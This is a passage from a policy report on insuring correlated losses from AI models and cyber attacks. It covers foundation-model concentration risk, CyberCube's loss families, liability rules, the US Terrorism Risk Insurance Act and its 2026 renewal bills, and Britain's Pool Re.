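
### One faulty model, many policies

Three providers serve more than 80% of foundation-model deployments, so the largest must serve more than a quarter. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, half of them use a foundation model, and each of those relies on one provider. If their choices match the providers' market shares, a fault at the largest provider would affect at least 1,300 of them. If one in ten of those had a $1m claim, the insurer would owe about $130m.

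Eight insurers of that size would have more than 1,000 claims between them. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by CSIS, said that insurers cannot afford for one provider's mistake to turn into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Counting clients by provider gives an insurer only an upper limit on the number of claims, and the real number could be much smaller. A provider usually runs several versions of its models at once, and some customers stay on an older version after an update. A provider's share of deployments is also not the same as its share of losses.

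To estimate losses from an AI model, an insurer needs to know what each client does with it. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum note in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report for the modelling firm CyberCube, that an outside scan may show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. A questionnaire helps, but the answers soon go out of date. They think insurers will need frequent access, with the client's consent, to information from inside the client's network.

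Their framework sorts AI losses into six families according to what goes wrong:

- The AI's design creates legal liability, for instance through its training data.
- The AI gives a person bad information.
- The AI makes a bad decision itself.
- A bad decision or malicious instruction causes physical harm.
- Attackers use AI, or exploit weaknesses in it.
- Part of the AI supply chain fails, such as a foundation model.

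The sixth family is the most obvious source of correlated losses because it can affect every user of a model at once. But a faulty model can also cause losses in the second, third and fourth families, so an insurer cannot contain the accumulation of losses by monitoring only the sixth.

CyberCube sets the families against eleven kinds of policy in a grid and leaves every cell blank. Each insurer has to fill in its own grid because the answers depend on the wording of its policies (Hinton, 2026, *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

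Suppose a provider releases a new version of its model that sometimes misplaces a decimal point when it converts units. After ten days the provider discovers the error and takes the model offline for 36 hours. A travel agency built on the model loses its bookings for that time. An engineering consultancy has used the model to check the loads on a building, and its client must pay for a redesign. A garden supplier's chatbot has told customers to mix a pesticide at ten times the safe strength, and some are ill.

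| Loss | Policy | If the policy does not mention AI | If the insurer has restricted AI cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's lost bookings | Cyber | May pay, after the waiting period | Pays up to a low cap, or nothing |
| The redesign | The consultancy's professional liability | Probably pays | Pays nothing under wording like Berkley's |
| The customers' illnesses | The supplier's general liability | Probably pays | Pays nothing under the ISO exclusion |

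The agency has the least certain claim. No one attacked it, so it needs a policy that covers a supplier's mistakes, and the insurer may argue that a model its owner deliberately switched off has not failed. With a 12-hour waiting period, it can claim for at most 24 of the 36 hours. If the model had also sold tickets at a tenth of their price during the ten days, the agency might have no cover for that loss. Laux and colleagues point out that a firm whose AI harms only itself may lack cover, while harm to others can trigger several liability policies.

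The agency's part of the example is plausible. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and the model returned on 1 July with new safeguards. Laux and colleagues describe this as the first time the American government had directly forced the shutdown of a consumer AI model. Few firms can have come to depend on the model in three days, but a similar order against an established model would interrupt thousands of businesses even though nothing had failed technically.

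In the decimal-point case, one insurer could cover all three clients, and its cyber, professional and general liability departments might each see an isolated claim. The claim for lost bookings would reach the insurer within weeks, but the engineering error might not be discovered for years. By then the losses could fall under different years' policies and reinsurance contracts, with separate disputes under each about whether they were one event.

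The insurers also could not expect to recover much from the provider. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. But OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other providers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS. If the consultancy paid $60,000 a year for the model and its client's redesign cost $3m, the consultancy's insurer could recover at most $60,000. Several providers promise to protect customers from copyright claims, but that promise would not cover this loss.

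RAND's researchers also describe a correlated loss that can occur without a faulty model. Hinton reports that they call it a legal shock, in which a court ruling or enforcement action makes a common practice unlawful and exposes many companies at once. If a court decided that a widespread way of screening job applicants with AI was discriminatory, employers using models from different providers could all face claims, so spreading clients across providers would not protect an insurer. The employers might also have used the practice for years before the ruling.

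### Available limits and known exposures

The largest specialist AI policies offer $25m to $50m per client, according to CSIS. Armilla, which arranges AI cover backed by other insurers, raised its limit to $25m in January 2026, and AIUC advertises $50m. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. This appears to be the largest publicly known AI limit.

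Anthropic's $1.5bn settlement is five times as large. The company is reportedly paying some of it from its own funds, though EconoFact says it is unclear how much. Kalinich has said the insurance market does not yet have enough capacity for model providers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the firms they insure. A captive can help a developer organise its reserves and buy reinsurance, but without reinsurance the developer still bears the loss.

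These sums establish that insurers will not sell a leading AI developer enough cover for its largest lawsuits. They are little evidence about correlated losses, because a copyright case against one developer is one large claim. Insurers can handle such claims by sharing a policy among many insurers, as they do for large industrial sites. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Kalinich also thinks that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss from one client.

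Developers' lawsuits are also a poor guide to what ordinary users of AI might owe. In the database of generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 of 249 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. In a separate database of generative AI incidents, 599 of 713 involved misinformation or deepfakes. A general liability insurer pricing a policy for a garden supplier with a chatbot would learn little from either database.

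CSIS cites the growth in litigation as a reason for the exclusions, reporting that the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. Hardly anyone used generative AI at work in 2021, so almost any later number would look large by comparison. The 137% growth in the last of those years is more informative, and fast enough to worry an insurer that sets its prices a year ahead.

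How much insurers might owe also depends on liability law, which courts have yet to settle for AI. Because AI systems are opaque, many legal scholars think victims will struggle to prove negligence or a defect. These scholars therefore favour strict liability, under which a business that sells AI pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can show the business was careless. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this rule would make insurance more expensive for the people the rule is meant to help. Suppose an AI product injures someone whose health insurance pays a $50,000 hospital bill. Under strict liability, the seller's insurer would routinely cover the same injury, and customers would pay for that second layer through higher prices.

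Geistfeld leaves open the possibility that strict liability could benefit customers, if it makes AI safer and that benefit exceeds the extra cost of insurance. There is also less duplicate insurance where health insurers can recover what they paid from the seller. The choice of rule also affects who bears correlated losses. If each victim of a faulty model must prove negligence, many will fail or never sue, and their losses will stay with them or their own insurers. Strict liability would shift more of those losses, all at once, to the liability insurers of the firms that sold the AI products.

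### The case that AI cover will grow

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning AI. Insurers also sell small amounts of affirmative AI cover, which is how cyber insurance began. Abraham and Sharkey want courts and lawmakers to consider AI liability one category at a time, so that trouble insuring one kind of harm does not lead people to conclude that all AI liability is uninsurable.

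The history of cyber insurance is on their side. It too began with very low limits, and it is now a business of many billions of dollars. (Abraham and Sharkey put it at $16.6bn in the United States alone, which is more than Swiss Re's estimate for the whole world in 2026, but their argument works just as well with a smaller number.)

Affirmative AI cover is also further along than their phrase "tiny bits" might suggest. Munich Re has sold it since 2018, backing AI companies' promises to customers that their models will perform to an agreed standard. In late 2024, AXA XL added cover for firms that build their own generative AI systems, including cover for losses from corrupted training data. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

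The exclusions fit Abraham and Sharkey's prediction. Insurers excluded cyber losses from property policies and sold separate cyber cover, and they may be doing the same with AI. Once a general liability policy clearly excludes generative AI, the policyholder has a reason to buy an AI policy, and the insurer selling it can charge for the risk. Jia and colleagues expect AI insurance to follow a similar path, from narrow early products to broader ones.

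CSIS doubts that firms can wait for an AI insurance market to develop. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS argues that insurers never developed a way to verify that clients were as secure as they claimed. Companies are adopting AI much faster. This is a fair concern about timing, but it does not show that the market will fail to develop.

The cyber precedent is much less reassuring for correlated losses. Cyber insurance grew while insurers kept limits low, imposed waiting periods and excluded attacks that cripple a state. If AI insurers did the same, they would cover a consultancy's hallucinated calculation but leave firms with most of the loss when a foundation model fails. Silent cover might pay for one such failure, but insurers would not have priced the risk and would probably exclude it afterwards.

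Abraham and Sharkey's advice to separate the categories is more useful, though insurers could divide claims by cause rather than by type of harm. Abraham and Sharkey give bodily injury and property damage as an example of a category that courts can consider separately. But one faulty update can cause illnesses, redesigns and lost bookings together, so dividing claims by type of harm does not separate the correlated ones. An insurer could cover an error that affects only one client up to a high limit, and set a much lower limit for losses from a fault that affects all of a provider's customers.

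*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that insurers will introduce special limits or exclusions for failures at a model provider well before any government scheme appears. Such clauses would bring back some of the trouble with the war exclusions, because someone would have to prove where the fault began. A client might blame its own settings, which the policy covers in full, while the insurer blames the provider's update. The provider would hold much of the evidence and have its own reasons not to share it.

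## The US terrorism insurance programme and its limited reach over cyber attacks

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, ordinary US commercial insurance policies covered terrorism, either expressly or because they did not exclude it. After the attacks, insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude it, and by early 2002 most regulators had agreed, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, under which the federal government reinsures terrorism losses without charging a premium.

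Some advocates of a cyber backstop want to build on this programme. It has never paid a claim, and its definition of terrorism leaves out most of the cyber and AI losses that worry insurers.

### How terrorism cover disappeared and returned

The September 11 attacks cost insurers more than $40bn, according to *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization* (Recamara, 2026). That is about $60bn in today's money. Insurers had usually charged nothing extra for terrorism risk, had little past data on it, and faced attackers who chose their targets. Reinsurers pulled back at the same time, so insurers that went on selling terrorism cover would have had to keep much more of the risk themselves.

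Lenders often require a building to be insured before they finance it, so the exclusions threatened construction. Trout and colleagues write that the collapse of terrorism insurance stopped building work and grounded aircraft. They warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100bn of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) is more cautious about 2002, saying only that some observers feared a wide economic impact.

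Congress meant the programme to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built enough capacity to cover terrorism themselves. It has renewed the programme four times, most recently to the end of 2027. The original Act covered only foreign terrorism, and the 2007 renewal added domestic attacks.

### Who pays after a certified attack

TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance. The terms cannot differ materially from those for other losses, so an insurer that offers $10m of cover for a fire cannot offer only $1m for a terrorist bombing. The client may decline the cover. The programme excludes life, health and household insurance.

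After an attack, insurers pay their clients' claims. They can then ask the Treasury for part of the money back, but only if the Treasury Secretary has certified the attack as an act of terrorism. The Secretary cannot certify an attack that caused $5m or less in insured losses, and nobody can challenge the Secretary's decision in court. The Treasury also pays only if the year's certified losses across all insurers exceed $200m, a threshold known as the programme's trigger.

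Each insurer then bears a deductible, or retention, equal to 20% of its annual premiums in the covered lines. The Treasury pays 80% of the loss above that amount. An insurer with $1bn of relevant premiums and a $700m certified loss would therefore bear $300m, made up of the $200m deductible and 20% of the remaining $500m, and the Treasury would pay $400m.

| Part of the loss | Insurer pays | Treasury pays |
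|---|---|---|
| First $200m, the deductible | $200m | Nothing |
| Remaining $500m | $100m | $400m |
| Total | $300m | $400m |

The Act also caps the programme at $100bn of insured losses a year. Above that, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything, and policyholders bear the rest. Insurers can therefore calculate the most they could owe for certified terrorism in a year, but the Lloyd's exclusion of state-backed attacks does not let them do the same for cyber losses.

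Later the Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on insurers' premiums in the covered lines, including those of insurers that had no claims. This is called recoupment, and part of it is compulsory:

compulsory recoupment = 140% × (industry retention − insured losses that the Treasury did not reimburse)

For 2025 the industry retention was about $53.3bn or the year's total insured losses, whichever was lower. If the $700m loss in the example were the only one that year, the retention would be $700m. The Treasury would pay $400m of the loss and leave $300m unreimbursed, so it would have to collect 140% of the $400m, or $560m. That is a surcharge of less than 0.2% on the $314.1bn of premiums that insurers collected in the covered lines in 2024.

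The government is much more exposed to a huge attack. Suppose insured losses reach $90bn and the Treasury pays $40bn of them. Insurers have borne $50bn, so the Treasury must collect only about $4.6bn, which is 140% of $3.3bn. It may choose to recover the rest, but the additional surcharge cannot exceed 3% of premiums. Full recovery would take about four years at that rate and 2024 premium levels.

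So the federal cover has no upfront charge, but after a moderate attack, commercial policyholders would in effect repay the government with 40% on top. This repayment may be why the Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill renewing the programme to reduce the deficit by more than $1bn. It estimates that the bill would raise federal spending and revenue by several billion dollars each (Congressional Record, 2026).

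Insurers would also bear more of a large loss than the 80% federal share suggests. The industry's deductibles total 20% of $314.1bn, or about $63bn. If another attack cost $60bn and the claims fell on insurers in proportion to their premiums, no insurer's claims would exceed its deductible and the Treasury would pay nothing. Claims from a bombing would be more concentrated, so the insurers of the damaged buildings would probably receive federal money.

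### Cyber policies under the programme

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) barely mentions cyber attacks, and for years insurers were unsure whether it applied to cyber policies. Some insurers had reported those policies as professional liability insurance, which Congress removed from the programme in 2005. In 2016 state regulators created a separate reporting category for cyber liability. The Treasury then issued guidance that stand-alone policies in this category count as property and casualty insurance under TRIA.

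Insurers must therefore offer terrorism cover with these policies and can seek reimbursement for certified losses. An insurer cannot sell a policy that pays when criminals wipe a client's servers but not when terrorists do, unless the client has declined the terrorism cover. The guidance brought cyber policies into the programme but did not change the definition of terrorism or the loss thresholds, so few cyber attacks qualify.

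The deductible also fits cyber insurance badly, because it depends on an insurer's premiums in all covered lines. Suppose an insurer collects $1bn in those lines, including $50m from cyber policies. A certified cyber attack would have to cost it more than $200m, four years of its cyber premiums, before the Treasury paid anything. An insurer that collected the same $50m but sold only cyber policies would have a deductible of $10m.

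A large insurer can probably survive a $200m loss, and the backstop would protect it from a much larger one. But in the global malware model described earlier, insurers' worst-case losses were about $27bn worldwide, less than half of American insurers' combined deductibles. Even if the Treasury certified such an attack, large general insurers might have to pay most of their claims themselves.

### Which attacks count as terrorism

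To certify an attack, the Treasury Secretary must find that it was violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and that it caused damage in the United States, with exceptions for American aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions abroad. The Secretary must also find that one or more individuals carried it out as part of an effort to coerce American civilians or to influence the American government by coercion.

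The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, studied whether cyber attacks would meet these tests. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* explains that the GAO expected difficulty with all three. A data breach or a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops working, may disrupt a firm without being violent or dangerous, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO report recommends DHS and Treasury assess federal response to cyber attacks* (2022). The location of the damage can also be unclear. If hackers wipe servers in Ireland and an American company loses sales at home, its insurer would have to argue that the lost sales are damage in the United States.

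The table applies the tests to three events that could cause correlated losses, and to a politically motivated attack for comparison.

| Event | Violent or dangerous? | Damage in the United States? | Meant to coerce Americans or their government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat of NotPetya | Probably, if it destroys data and stops factories | Yes, in part | Probably not |
| A ransom attack on hundreds of hospitals | Yes, if it endangers patients | Yes | No, if the gang only wants money |
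| A faulty update to a foundation model | Depends on what the model controls | Yes | No |
| An attack on the power grid to force a change in US policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Treasury probably could not certify a repeat of NotPetya as terrorism, because the original was aimed mainly at Ukraine and certification would require evidence that the attackers were also trying to coerce Americans. Russia's involvement would not itself rule out certification. TRIA excludes attacks in the course of a war only if Congress has declared the war, which it last did in 1942, and even then the programme still covers workers' compensation claims.

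The ransom gang does use coercion, but only to make the hospitals' managers pay. If it instead demanded that the US government lift sanctions on a country, an attack with the same malware could qualify. The accidental AI failure could not qualify, however many firms it affected, because nobody meant to coerce anyone. For the same reason, the programme would not have helped insurers with losses from CrowdStrike's faulty file.

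The wartime attack on Stryker, which the Iran-linked group Handala claimed, is a closer case. It might pass the test of motive if the hackers were trying to change American policy rather than just take revenge. The year's certified losses would still have to exceed $200m for the programme to pay. By late September 2026 the Treasury had never certified an attack of any kind, according to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026).

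Even a certified attack may produce no federal payment if the private policy excludes it, because the Treasury reimburses only what insurers owe their clients. The Congressional Research Service points out this problem for nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, and it also applies to state cyber attacks. Suppose a foreign government shuts down the American power grid to change US policy. The attack fits the definition of terrorism, but all four Lloyd's model clauses would exclude losses on computers in the United States. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on the same terms as other cover, but this duty would probably not override such a clause, because the clause applies whether or not the attack is terrorism.

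The federal programme and private cyber cover therefore overlap very little. Private policies often cover criminal attacks and accidents, but TRIA does not reimburse those losses. State attacks that cripple the country could qualify under TRIA, but many private policies exclude them. The overlap is limited to politically motivated attacks that do serious damage but either have no state behind them or do not cripple the country.

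### The inquiry into a separate cyber backstop

When Congress renewed TRIA in 2019, it asked GAO to study cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power and water supplies. In its June 2022 report, GAO recommended that the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and the government's cyber security agency, CISA, jointly assess whether catastrophic cyber attacks justified a federal insurance response. According to HSToday, neither had done so, and officials told GAO this was partly because they lacked data.

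According to a summary by the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group, GAO also advised that any federal scheme should have clear criteria for what it covers, specific security requirements, and a dedicated source of funding to which everyone in the market contributes. TRIA does poorly by these standards. Its criteria are clear enough for a bomb in an office building but not for most malware, it has no cyber security requirements, and policyholders contribute only after an attack.

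In September 2022, the U.S. Department of the Treasury asked for public comments on which cyber incidents count as catastrophic, how to measure their cost, how a federal response might be structured and what security measures it should require. ExecutiveGov's *Treasury Department Solicits Comments on Potential Federal Cyber Insurance* gives the deadline as 14 November.

In March 2024 the Treasury told GAO that it had completed an initial assessment and would explore what form a federal response should take, which suggests officials had found at least some case for one. But in September 2025 GAO told Congress that the Treasury had not said when it would finish or share its results. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still cited the 2022 recommendation but mentioned no answer to it. Four years after GAO's report, the government had neither proposed nor publicly rejected a cyber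 backstop.

The Washington think tank FDD (2025) urged Congress to add cyber reinsurance when it renewed TRIA, arguing that federal reinsurance would lower insurers' cost of capital and let them cover more companies. The argument is sound for the most extreme losses, where the cost of capital makes up most of the price of cover. But cheaper capital would do little for firms that have turned down ordinary cyber cover. The definition of terrorism would also remain an obstacle unless Congress wrote a separate trigger for cyber losses, and GAO thought a separate programme might be necessary.

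### The renewal bills of 2026

Congress took up the renewal early and left cyber out of it. The House passed its bill by 373 votes to 15 on 29 June 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own bill, the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), by unanimous consent on 28 September.

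| | Current law | House bill | Senate bill as introduced in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme ends | 2027 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Losses an attack must exceed for certification | $5m | $10m from 2029 | $5m |
| Industry trigger | $200m a year | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Federal share above the deductible | 80% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Deadline for deciding on certification | None | 90 days after public notice, with a possible extension | None |
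| Provision on cyber attacks | None | None | None |

The higher certification threshold would seldom matter. Federal payments begin only when the year's losses exceed $200m, so an attack that costs $8m cannot trigger them alone. The threshold would matter only in a year with other certified attacks.

The House deadlines could matter more for a cyber attack. The Treasury would have to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider an attack, then decide whether to certify it within 90 days of the notice. If it lacked information, it could extend the review until a year after the damage occurred. After the deadline, it could no longer certify the attack.

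The American government took nearly eight months to blame Russia for the NotPetya attack. If the Treasury had begun a review under the House rules on the day of the attack, the ordinary period would have ended in October 2017, almost four months before the government blamed Russia. An extension would have given the Treasury until late June 2018. The APPA, which represents publicly owned electricity companies, says the House added flexibility to the timetable at the Treasury's request. That change was useful for cyber attacks, but the bill sets no deadline for starting a review, so insurers could still wait a long time to learn whether the Treasury would review an attack.

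The House Financial Services Committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have moved more of the risk to insurers, according to Hermann. The amendment would have raised the trigger to $250m, cut the federal share to 70%, extended the programme by only five years and ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee. In the earlier example, a 70% share would have cut the Treasury's payment from $400m to $350m.

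The House and Senate must still agree on one text. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* noted in July that the Senate version lacked the House's changes. After the Senate vote, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* that the bills still differed on key thresholds. There was no sign of an agreed version by early December. The programme continues until the end of 2027 either way, but insurers want an answer soon, partly because a one-year policy that starts in February 2027 runs past that date.

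### Did it raise take-up?

An estimated 60% to nearly 80% of businesses have terrorism cover, depending on the measure. Cover was scarce before Congress acted and widely available afterwards, so the programme as a whole very probably restored the market.

It is much harder to attribute take-up to the free reinsurance alone, because the same law made insurers offer the cover and lenders have their own reasons to demand it. Between 30% and 35% of terrorism cover comes inside broader policies at no separate charge, so some clients have it without deciding to buy it. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) breaks down take-up by state, but comparing states cannot isolate the programme's effect because the programme applies in all of them.

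The programme lapsed for 12 days at the start of 2015, which is the nearest thing to a test of how insurers would behave without it. The National Association of Realtors' *Insurance / Terrorism Insurance* says that when the programme has lapsed or come close, insurers have withdrawn cover or raised prices sharply. That is plausible, but estate agents have a strong interest in renewal. The lapse is also weak evidence of what a permanent end would do, because insurers expected Congress to renew the programme and had no time to develop an alternative.

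### Did it displace private cover?

According to Legis1, Steve Ellis of Taxpayers for Common Sense argues that insurers have pocketed terrorism premiums for years without paying out, and that a private market would grow if the government stopped providing free reinsurance. The Treasury estimates that insurers collected $68.3bn in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023.

That total is weak evidence of overcharging. Before deducting insurers' expenses, it only slightly exceeds the insured cost of the 2001 attacks in today's money, and an insurer of rare catastrophes should collect premiums for many years between large claims. The argument that the programme displaces private reinsurance is stronger, because no private reinsurer can undercut a competitor that charges nothing in advance. After more than two decades, there has been little apparent progress towards a lasting private replacement.

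Some evidence suggests that private insurers could take on more terrorism risk. About a quarter of the stand-alone terrorism policies sold in 2024 were not eligible for the programme, so some insurers sell this cover without federal help. From 2015 Congress gradually raised the trigger from $100m to $200m and cut the federal share from 85% to 80%, and terrorism insurance stayed widely available. But insurers knew that the government still backed the largest losses. The Treasury is uncertain whether cover would stay available and affordable without the programme.

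Supporters sometimes overstate their case too. Jimi Grande of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said the programme had supported a quarter-century of construction "at no cost to the taxpayers". The government has made no payments, but it has carried a risk that a private reinsurer would have charged for every year.

### Did it weaken precautions?

There is no direct evidence that building owners or insurers took less care because of TRIA. The programme leaves insurers with a large deductible and a fifth of the loss above it, so they still have reason to ask how well a client protects its building. But the federal layer costs a careful insurer the same in advance as a careless one, and recoupment spreads the cost of federal payments across insurers that may have had nothing to do with the loss. In theory, this weakens insurers' incentive to avoid the most dangerous concentrations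 of risk.

Better evidence about terrorism would still be a poor guide to cyber attacks. A landlord can install barriers and hire guards but has little influence over whether terrorists attack the city. Terrorists also adapt to whatever defences they meet, as Grande told Hemenway (2026) in *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor*. Companies have far more control over their cyber losses, so a federal scheme that made them less careful could increase those losses considerably. According to Nextgov's *GAO* (2022), GAO warned in 2022 that a federal cyber scheme could encourage such carelessness, so it wanted security requirements that TRIA has never had.

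## Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer

Britain also has state-backed reinsurance for terrorism, but British insurers pay for it every year, whether or not an attack happens. They own the reinsurer, Pool Re, which builds up a fund from their premiums and pays the British Treasury a fee for an unlimited guarantee. Since 2018 Pool Re has covered some cyber attacks, as long as they cause physical damage.

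### Two bombs in the City of London

In April 1992 the IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district. Losses from earlier attacks were already mounting, and Pool Re's chief executive, Tom Clementi, says in City AM's *Pool Re* that this one finally led private insurers to withdraw terrorism cover. Businesses in the big cities then struggled to insure their buildings. The government and the insurance industry set up Pool Re in 1993 to restore the cover.

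In 1993 another bomb in the City, at Bishopsgate, cost insurers about £700m, and more than half of that fell on Pool Re, according to The Independent. Pool Re's premium income was then only £222m, below the £350m a year its planners had expected, because firms outside the big cities were slower to buy cover. The government insisted on sharp price rises.

Pool Re has never drawn on the guarantee. Pool Re (2026) reports paying £634m for 13 attacks since 1993. In the nine years to March 2025, it had only one claim, for £787,000.

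### Who pays after an attack

A member insurer pays its client's claim first. It can recover the part above its retention from Pool Re if the Treasury certifies the attack as terrorism or a tribunal decides that it was. American insurers have no such tribunal to appeal to. The Treasury certified an arson attack in March 2026 that burned three ambulances and damaged a synagogue in north London. The resulting claim was smaller than the insurer's retention, so Pool Re paid nothing.

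Pool Re can draw on several layers of money to cover a large attack. The table lists them in the order they pay, as of 31 March 2026.

| Layer | Amount |
|---|---|
| Member insurers' retentions | £0.45bn |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45bn |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10bn |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75bn |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99bn |
| Fees already paid to the Treasury | £2.37bn |
| Treasury loan | Unlimited |

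In April the members' retentions rose to £536m, and Pool Re added a second £100m bond. Suppose an attack after that cost members £3bn and every member's claims used up its retention. Members would bear £536m, bond investors £200m and private reinsurers £2bn. Pool Re would pay the remaining £264m from its fund. A real bomb would hit some insurers much harder than others, so the members would bear less and the fund more.

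The first six layers protect the taxpayer with about £10.7bn from outside government. Pool Re's figure of £13.1bn is too generous because it includes the £2.37bn of fees, which the government can use for public services (Pool Re, 2024). If the Treasury has spent the fees, it would have to find that money again after an attack.

Even so, the British state pays much later than the American one, which has no such fund to exhaust first.

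### Who pays before an attack

In the year to March 2026, members paid Pool Re £266.7m in premiums. The Treasury takes half of the premiums and a quarter of Pool Re's surplus, a total of £233.1m that year, or 87% of premiums. Private reinsurance cost another £52.2m. Together these payments exceeded the premiums, so Pool Re relied on its investments, which earned £493.5m. It also paid its members a dividend of £86.4m.

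American insurers pay nothing for state cover before an attack. The British fee gives the state income in quiet years. It also leaves private reinsurers some room to compete, since the state's cover is not free. The Treasury's money would be a loan, though its agreement with Pool Re does not require repayment in every case.

The fee is a poor measure of the risk, because it rises when Pool Re's investments do well, even if the terrorist threat has fallen. But it does not look too low. Private reinsurers are charging £46.4m for the current year of their £2.75bn layer, about 1.7% of their maximum payout. At that rate, the £233m fee would buy £13.8bn of cover, and the Treasury is much less likely to have to pay than they are. The comparison does not hold for a nuclear attack on a large city, which could cost many times £13.8bn.

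### A fire and a wiped server

Pool Re added a cyber exclusion in 2002, when it widened its cover to include chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Such exclusions were common after the millennium bug scare, according to Intelligent Insurer (2017). Pool Re's managers later concluded that hackers could in theory cause physical damage remotely, and in 2017 the Treasury agreed to let it cover that damage. From April 2018, firms that bought standard terrorism cover from a member got the extension automatically (Willis Towers Watson, *Pool Re broadens its reach*, 2018).

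The risk of cyber terrorism was hypothetical. In a 2018 presentation on a study commissioned by Pool Re, Cambridge Judge Business School (2020) reported no known attack that met the study's definition of cyber terrorism, and little evidence that terrorist groups had put much time or money into physical cyber attacks. Private reinsurers were also willing to take on the risk, and that year 47 of them included it in the £2.1bn of cover they sold to Pool Re, Insurance Journal (2018) reported.

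Suppose a terrorist group hacks the controls of a chemical plant and starts a fire. The fire does £40m of damage, and the plant loses another £20m while it is shut. Pool Re covers both losses above the insurer's retention. Pool Re's scheme guide uses a £5m retention for this kind of attack as an illustration (Pool Re, 2024). With that retention, the plant's insurer would pay £5m and Pool Re £55m.

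If the same group instead erases the data that the plant needs to run, the plant again loses £20m while it is shut, but nothing burns. Pool Re pays nothing, because it does not count data as property. It separately covers business lost without physical damage, for instance when police close a street after a bomb, but that cover excludes cyber attacks. In the earlier example, a café next to the burning plant would therefore probably get nothing from Pool Re for the days it spent behind a police cordon, though it would have been covered if a bomb had started the fire.

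The attackers must also have a link to an organisation that uses force or violence to overthrow or influence a government. A ransom gang has no such link, and neither does an AI developer that releases a faulty update. It is less clear whether attacks by states qualify. Pool Re put some examples involving foreign states to the Treasury in 2024. The Treasury has since published guidance on what counts as terrorism, but this did not change Pool Re's cover. If NotPetya were repeated, most victims' losses would fall outside the cover anyway, because the malware destroyed data but left buildings and machinery intact.

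### From single buildings to whole portfolios

S&P Global explained that Pool Re used to price each risk individually, at rates that depended on the building's zone. Since April 2025, Pool Re has charged each insurer one annual premium for all the terrorism risk the insurer passes to it. Pool Re uses a terrorism risk model to calculate the premium, which it smooths to avoid sudden jumps.

Each insurer has a minimum retention but can choose a higher one and pay less. According to its *Note for Members on changes to Scheme Documents* (2024), Pool Re intended to make the minimum a worse deal over time. Members' combined retentions rose from £275m before the scheme changed to £452m after it, and to £536m a year later. Part of the first rise may reflect the new minimums, but Pool Re attributes the second to members' own choices.

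Insurers now have one retention for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and another for everything else. In the scheme guide's example, the first is £5m and the second £7.5m. If an insurer has £6.5m of losses from the first group in a year and £4.2m from the second, it bears £7.5m of the total, because the higher retention is the most it can owe. Pool Re hopes insurers will keep more of the risk from ordinary bombs if they do not also have to keep more of the risk from the first group.

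After the change, a member must still pass all its eligible terrorism policies to Pool Re, so it cannot keep the policies on country warehouses and pass on only those on office towers in the City. Firms that buy cover must likewise insure all their properties, with some exceptions. Both rules limit adverse selection, and a cyber scheme would need similar ones.

Despite the guarantee, most small firms do not buy terrorism cover. More than three decades after Pool Re began, it found that 19 out of 20 small and medium-sized businesses had none. Many do not realise that their ordinary property policy may pay nothing if a fire turns out to be terrorism. In April 2026 Pool Re began giving insurers a discount if they include terrorism cover in these firms' standard policies at little or no extra cost. It expects insurers to need six to nine months to change their products, so it is too early to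 judge the results.

### Discounts for protective measures

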